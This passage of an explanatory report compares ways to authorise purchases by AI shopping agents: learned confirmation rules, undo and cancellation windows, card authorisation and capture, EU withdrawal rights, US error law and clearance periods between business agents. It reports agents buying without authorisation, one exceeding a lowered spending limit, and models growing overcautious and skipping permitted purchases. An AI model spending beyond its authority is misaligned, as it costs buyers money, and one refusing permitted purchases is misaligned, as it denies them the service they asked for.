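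Once a platform has learned a boundary, it has to make the agent follow it. The researchers turned each annotator's weights into a short list of rules, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the agent's instructions. Unauthorised purchases fell for all 16 models, by an average of 35 percentage points. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people wrote the rules themselves, and most of the rules were some form of "ask me first".

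| Model | Unauthorised cases in which it bought, without the rules | With the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The models also became too cautious in some cases, failing to make 36 percent of the permitted automatic purchases, up from 15 percent. The researchers tested the rules on the same cases they had derived them from, so the test measured whether a model follows the rules, not whether the rules suit new orders. Even the best model broke the rules in 11 percent of the unauthorised cases, and preventing those purchases would require enforcing the rules in code.

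If each answer takes 30 seconds, collecting 30 to 40 of them also takes 15 to 20 minutes of the buyer's time, as long as 30 to 40 confirmations. Hotels would need a separate set of answers. Ordinary approvals can't replace these answers because they don't show that the buyer wants fewer questions. To collect answers through confirmations, a platform would have to add a second question to some of them: "Could I have bought this without asking you?"

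## Executing first and leaving time to cancel

The designs so far get the buyer's consent before any money is spent, either order by order or through limits signed in advance. An agent can instead buy the running shoes at once, tell the buyer ("I've ordered black running shoes, size 9, for $100. Tap here within an hour to cancel"), and treat silence as consent. A buyer who is happy with the order doesn't have to do anything, and one who is away from the phone still gets the shoes.

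### The argument for undo

Interface designers have long argued that software should let people reverse an action instead of asking whether they are sure. According to Salon (2000), Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, observed that people soon stop thinking about routine procedures. After a few "Are you sure?" boxes, they click "OK" out of habit, even when the box warns that they are about to erase a disk. Salon concludes that a general undo feature would be "far better" than a yes-or-no question.

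His son Aza Raskin took up the argument in 2007 in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. Louder warnings don't help, he argues, because people get used to those too. Making people type something doesn't reliably help either. The game *Guild Wars* had players type a character's name before deleting it, which made them concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they wanted to delete the character. Gmail simply deleted an email and offered a link to bring it back. (Having a buyer type in their shoe size is a little different, because the size is part of what they need to check.)

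Thunderguy's *Undo is better than Confirm* argues that a confirmation requires another action after a deliberate click, while the person can ignore an undo link. It adds that a confirmation may not catch an accidental click, since someone who is already clicking may well click the confirmation too.

These arguments come from designers, who support them more with examples than with measurements, and some go too far. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a 2005 column for programmers, Platt says he has never seen anyone click "No", but Claude Code's users often say no when it shows them a plan. Still, most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, much as the Raskins would have predicted.

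Undo also works only if someone can reverse the effect. MSDN Magazine (2018) recommends a second person's approval for an expensive and irreversible operation, since a confirmation box wouldn't protect it. Readers of Aza Raskin's essay pointed out that undo gets complicated when several people edit the same document, because someone may already have built on the change. A purchase always carries this risk, because the merchant may have packed the shoes before the buyer changes their mind.

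The person must also notice the mistake in time. One of Raskin's readers argued that people who wrongly delete their work almost always realise it within a second or two. They know what they meant to do and can see that something else happened. A buyer whose agent picked size 8 by mistake hasn't clicked anything, so they don't see the mistake happen. They have to open a message that requires no answer and read it closely enough to find the error.

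### Reserving the money and taking it

A card payment has two stages. In the first, authorisation, the bank that issued the card approves and reserves the amount. The buyer can't spend that $100 elsewhere, but the merchant doesn't have it yet. The merchant takes the money in the second stage, capture, which may follow immediately or wait until the shoes are ready to ship.

If the merchant cancels before capture, it sends a void. The bank then releases the reservation, and no money changes hands. After capture, the merchant has to make a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction. A refund can take several days to arrive, and the payment provider often keeps its fee for the original payment. Even after a void, someone who used a debit card can be unable to spend the $100 for a while if their bank is slow to release it.

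A cancellation window can fall at several points in this sequence:

| When the buyer can cancel | What cancelling involves | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent places the order | The agent abandons the checkout | The price may rise or the shoes may sell out |
| After authorisation, before capture | The merchant voids the payment | The merchant has to keep the shoes aside |
| After capture, before shipping | The merchant refunds the payment | The fee, and a wait for the money |
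| After delivery | The buyer sends the shoes back and gets a refund | Postage, handling and trouble |

An agent platform can provide the earliest window on its own by waiting an hour before it sends the call that completes the checkout. This only delays the purchase, so it doesn't help with goods that sell out quickly. The window between authorisation and capture secures the shoes and keeps cancelling cheap, but the merchant has to cooperate. ACP's cancel call closes a checkout that the buyer hasn't paid for, so the merchant would have to offer another way to cancel a completed order.

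ChatGPT Wallet also can't treat a missing reply as approval, because it releases a payment token only after the user scans a fingerprint. Under AP2, the buyer could sign an open mandate beforehand and then use the cancellation window to stop any order that fell within the mandate's limits.

With some payments, the merchant never has a chance to void the transaction. A transfer through a service such as Zelle goes straight to the recipient, and the sender usually can't recall it. Any cancellation window for these payments has to come before the money is sent.

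Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the payment either. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the payment may still be waiting at the payment provider, or it may have gone through with only the reply lost. The business therefore has to find out which payments have gone through and whether any more still can. It wouldn't learn either from a "Cancel" button that only stopped the agent, so the buyer shouldn't see "Cancelled" until the merchant has confirmed the cancellation.

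### What the window costs the merchant

During the cancellation window, the merchant can't sell the shoes to anyone else and shouldn't start packing them. An hour's delay hardly matters for most shoes, but it matters more for a hot meal, a same-day delivery or a limited release. In a limited release, a cancelled pair may return to sale after the other customers have left. Someone could also have agents order every pair and cancel the ones they couldn't resell.

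In exchange, the merchant handles fewer returns. Suppose that 60 percent of buyers read the agent's message within the hour and that those who read it notice 80 percent of wrong orders. At a 5 percent error rate, buyers cancel 2.4 of every 100 orders. If each return would have cost the merchant $10 in postage and handling, the window saves 24 cents per order, so the merchant should offer it if holding an order for an hour costs less than that.

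A merchant has the least reason to offer a cancellation window on final-sale shoes, because it has no returns to avoid and loses a sale with each cancellation unless someone else buys the pair. Buyers would benefit most from a window on these purchases because they can't return the shoes.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the existing systems for handling purchase errors and returns will also work for agents. Merchants and payment companies can refuse requests from an agent company that causes too many returns or chargebacks, which gives that company a reason to reduce errors. This incentive protects merchants, but it would be weak for final-sale shoes that the buyer keeps and never wears.

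### Confirming, cancelling or returning the shoes

The table compares three policies for the running shoes, with the same values as before. Reading the agent's message takes 30 seconds, the same as answering a confirmation request, and 60 percent of buyers read it in time to cancel. Buyers can cancel for free within the hour, including for the final-sale pair.

| Average cost to the buyer | Confirm first | Buy, with an hour to cancel | Buy, with no window |
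| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order is right | $0.70 | $0.30 | $0 |
| The order is wrong, returnable shoes | $3.50 | $8.10 | $15.00 |
| The order is wrong, final-sale shoes | $16.50 | $41.90 | $80.00 |
| Average order, returnable shoes | $0.84 | $0.69 | $0.75 |
| Average order, final-sale shoes | $1.49 | $2.38 | $4.00 |

A confirmation costs the buyer more than twice as much as a cancellation window when the order is right, because everyone has to answer and 2 percent of good orders fall through, but the window does worse when the order is wrong, because 40 percent of buyers never look. With these numbers, the buyer does best with neither if a wrong order would cost less than $12.50, with a window if it would cost between $12.50 and about $24, and with a confirmation if it would cost more.

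The share of buyers who look is a guess, but the result for the returnable shoes doesn't depend on it. Even if nobody looked, the window would cost the buyer no more than having no window, and less than a confirmation. For the final-sale shoes, about 93 percent of buyers would have to look within the hour for the window to do as well as asking first. Buyers may all be asleep when an order is placed at 3 a.m., so a platform should start the hour when the buyer is likely to be awake, if the merchant agrees.

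A cancellation window is most useful when the goods are scarce and the buyer is away. In the concert example with a 10-minute hold, asking first costs the buyer an average of $19.45 more than buying without asking, because half the buyers answer too late. If the agent buys the ticket immediately and the buyer has an hour to cancel, the buyer is $2.58 better off than with no window. But ticket sellers often make sales final, and a seller with a sold-out show has little reason to change that for agents.

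Returning the shoes costs more than cancelling the order, but it lets the buyer correct errors that neither a confirmation nor a message can reveal. A buyer can read "size 9, wide toe" on a screen and approve it, then put the shoes on and find that they pinch.

### Fourteen days to withdraw in Europe

European consumers already have much longer to cancel most online purchases. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys goods online from a business can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays to send the goods back.

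A shop generally can't remove this right by labelling new shoes "Final sale". So the buyer's loss on that pair would fall from $80 to about $15, and at a 5 percent error rate the agent should no longer ask for confirmation.

Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* lists exceptions to the right, including personalised goods and goods with a short shelf life. Mondaq adds certain hotel bookings, and the directive also excludes leisure services for a particular date, such as concerts. The buyer of the non-refundable hotel room could therefore still lose $220, so confirmation is still worthwhile for that booking.

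*New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, by De Smedt, reports that since 19 June 2026 online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function, often called the withdrawal button. According to Edwin Coe's *The EU's new withdrawal button*, the buyer first clicks a link labelled "withdraw from contract here" or similar and gives or checks their name, contact details and which contract they are withdrawing from. They then click "confirm withdrawal", a second step that lawmakers added to prevent accidental withdrawals.

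The rules don't fit an agent's purchase well. The Council of the EU (2023) reasoned that withdrawing from a contract shouldn't be more burdensome than entering it. A buyer whose agent ordered the shoes unprompted did nothing to enter the contract, so even two clicks to withdraw are more work. The function must also let people withdraw where they concluded the contract, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. If an agent placed the order from a chat, which the agent platform controls, it's unclear whether the merchant meets its duty with a button on its own website or must provide one in the chat too.

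It is also unclear whether telling an agent about cancellation and return terms counts as telling the consumer, as Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* points out. In Europe, the 14-day withdrawal period grows by 12 months if the seller fails to inform the consumer of the right to withdraw, so a shop that sent its terms only to the agent might have to accept withdrawals for more than a year.

Legal scholars in Europe have worked on such gaps for several years. Slides from the University of Reading (2023) on algorithmic contracts listed contract formation and "unexpected decisions" as the "big question" still to answer. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules for AI assistants that make contracts for consumers. These rules are proposals that courts do not have to follow unless lawmakers adopt them.

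### The American right to undo an error

The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases, but every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10, which appears in the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent provided no chance to prevent or correct it. An electronic agent here can be any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, such as a shop's ordinary checkout.

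The buyer must promptly tell the seller about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A buyer who wears the wrong shoes outside, for example, has probably lost the right to cancel.

| What went wrong | Does this part of section 10 cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| The buyer types 8 instead of 9 on the shop's own website | Yes, if the checkout gave no chance to correct it |
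| The buyer types 8 instead of 9 to their own shopping agent | Unclear, because the agent may not count as "another person's" |
| The buyer asks for size 9 and the agent orders size 8 | Probably not, because the buyer made no error |

The act's official comments support the last answer. They limit this right to human error and leave a machine's errors to other rules, mainly the general law of mistake. The Vermont Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is worded slightly more broadly, but the errors it covers are those "on the part of the individual", which still seems to require a mistake by a person.

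Some lawyers read the section more generously. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read it as letting customers reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* offers a similar reading. On this view, terms such as Target's couldn't remove the right, because the act doesn't allow contracts to vary it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* is more cautious. In one example, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a £250 pair from Britain. Proskauer thinks the user is responsible by default, though section 10 "may be relevant".

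The narrower reading fits the text better, but the question is largely untested, as Stern and Greenwood acknowledge. If the section doesn't apply, the buyer can try the law of mistake, which generally helps only if the merchant had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A hotel in Paris, France, might have reason to know if the agent's booking note mentioned a conference in Paris, Texas, but a shop has no reason to suspect an error in an ordinary order for size 8.

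A cancellation window could weaken the buyer's position. The official comments give a confirmation screen as an example of an opportunity to prevent an error, and an hour to cancel looks like an opportunity to correct one. Stern and Greenwood say that a customer who has such a chance and doesn't take it has arguably accepted the transaction. They also ask how long a reasonable review period would be. An hour may be enough for someone holding their phone, but a buyer who slept through it would have good reason to object that their silence wasn't acceptance.

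### Clearance periods between companies' agents

Business buyers can't rely on these rights, because the European one protects consumers and section 10's right to undo an error protects individuals. One alternative is the "clearance periods" that *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) proposed for marketplaces where companies' agents trade. These would give the people responsible for each agent time to intervene before a transaction clears. Researchers at the Gradient Institute in Australia wrote the report for the country's industry department.

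In one example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Negotiations take several days, and partway through, someone realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The supplier may then ship goods or commit its own subcontractors, leaving the buyer with little recourse beyond the marketplace's dispute process.

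A clearance period would give the company time to notice the error, but software could catch this kind of error without relying on anyone to read a message, by checking the current limit again just before the deal cleared.

The delay must be long enough for a cancellation to take effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example from a blockchain, a shared ledger that computers extend in batches called blocks. A $50,000 trade has to wait 64 blocks, and withdrawing the agent's permission takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner withdraws permission 5 blocks after the trade is submitted, the system rejects the trade. If she waits until block 50, the withdrawal becomes final around block 70, which may be too late. She can rely on only about the first 44 blocks. Likewise, if a cancellation takes 10 minutes to reach the warehouse, a one-hour window for the shoes is really 50 minutes.

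*RAILS* (2026) proposes a system for settling transactions between agents in which a payment needs more than the passage of time to become final. The evidence that the seller delivered must also be strong enough, the system must be sufficiently confident in its verdict, and the checkers must have no open dispute. Until then, the payment must stay reversible. This gives a buyer who misses the deadline some protection that a simple cancellation window lacks, but the seller may have to wait longer before it can safely spend the money.
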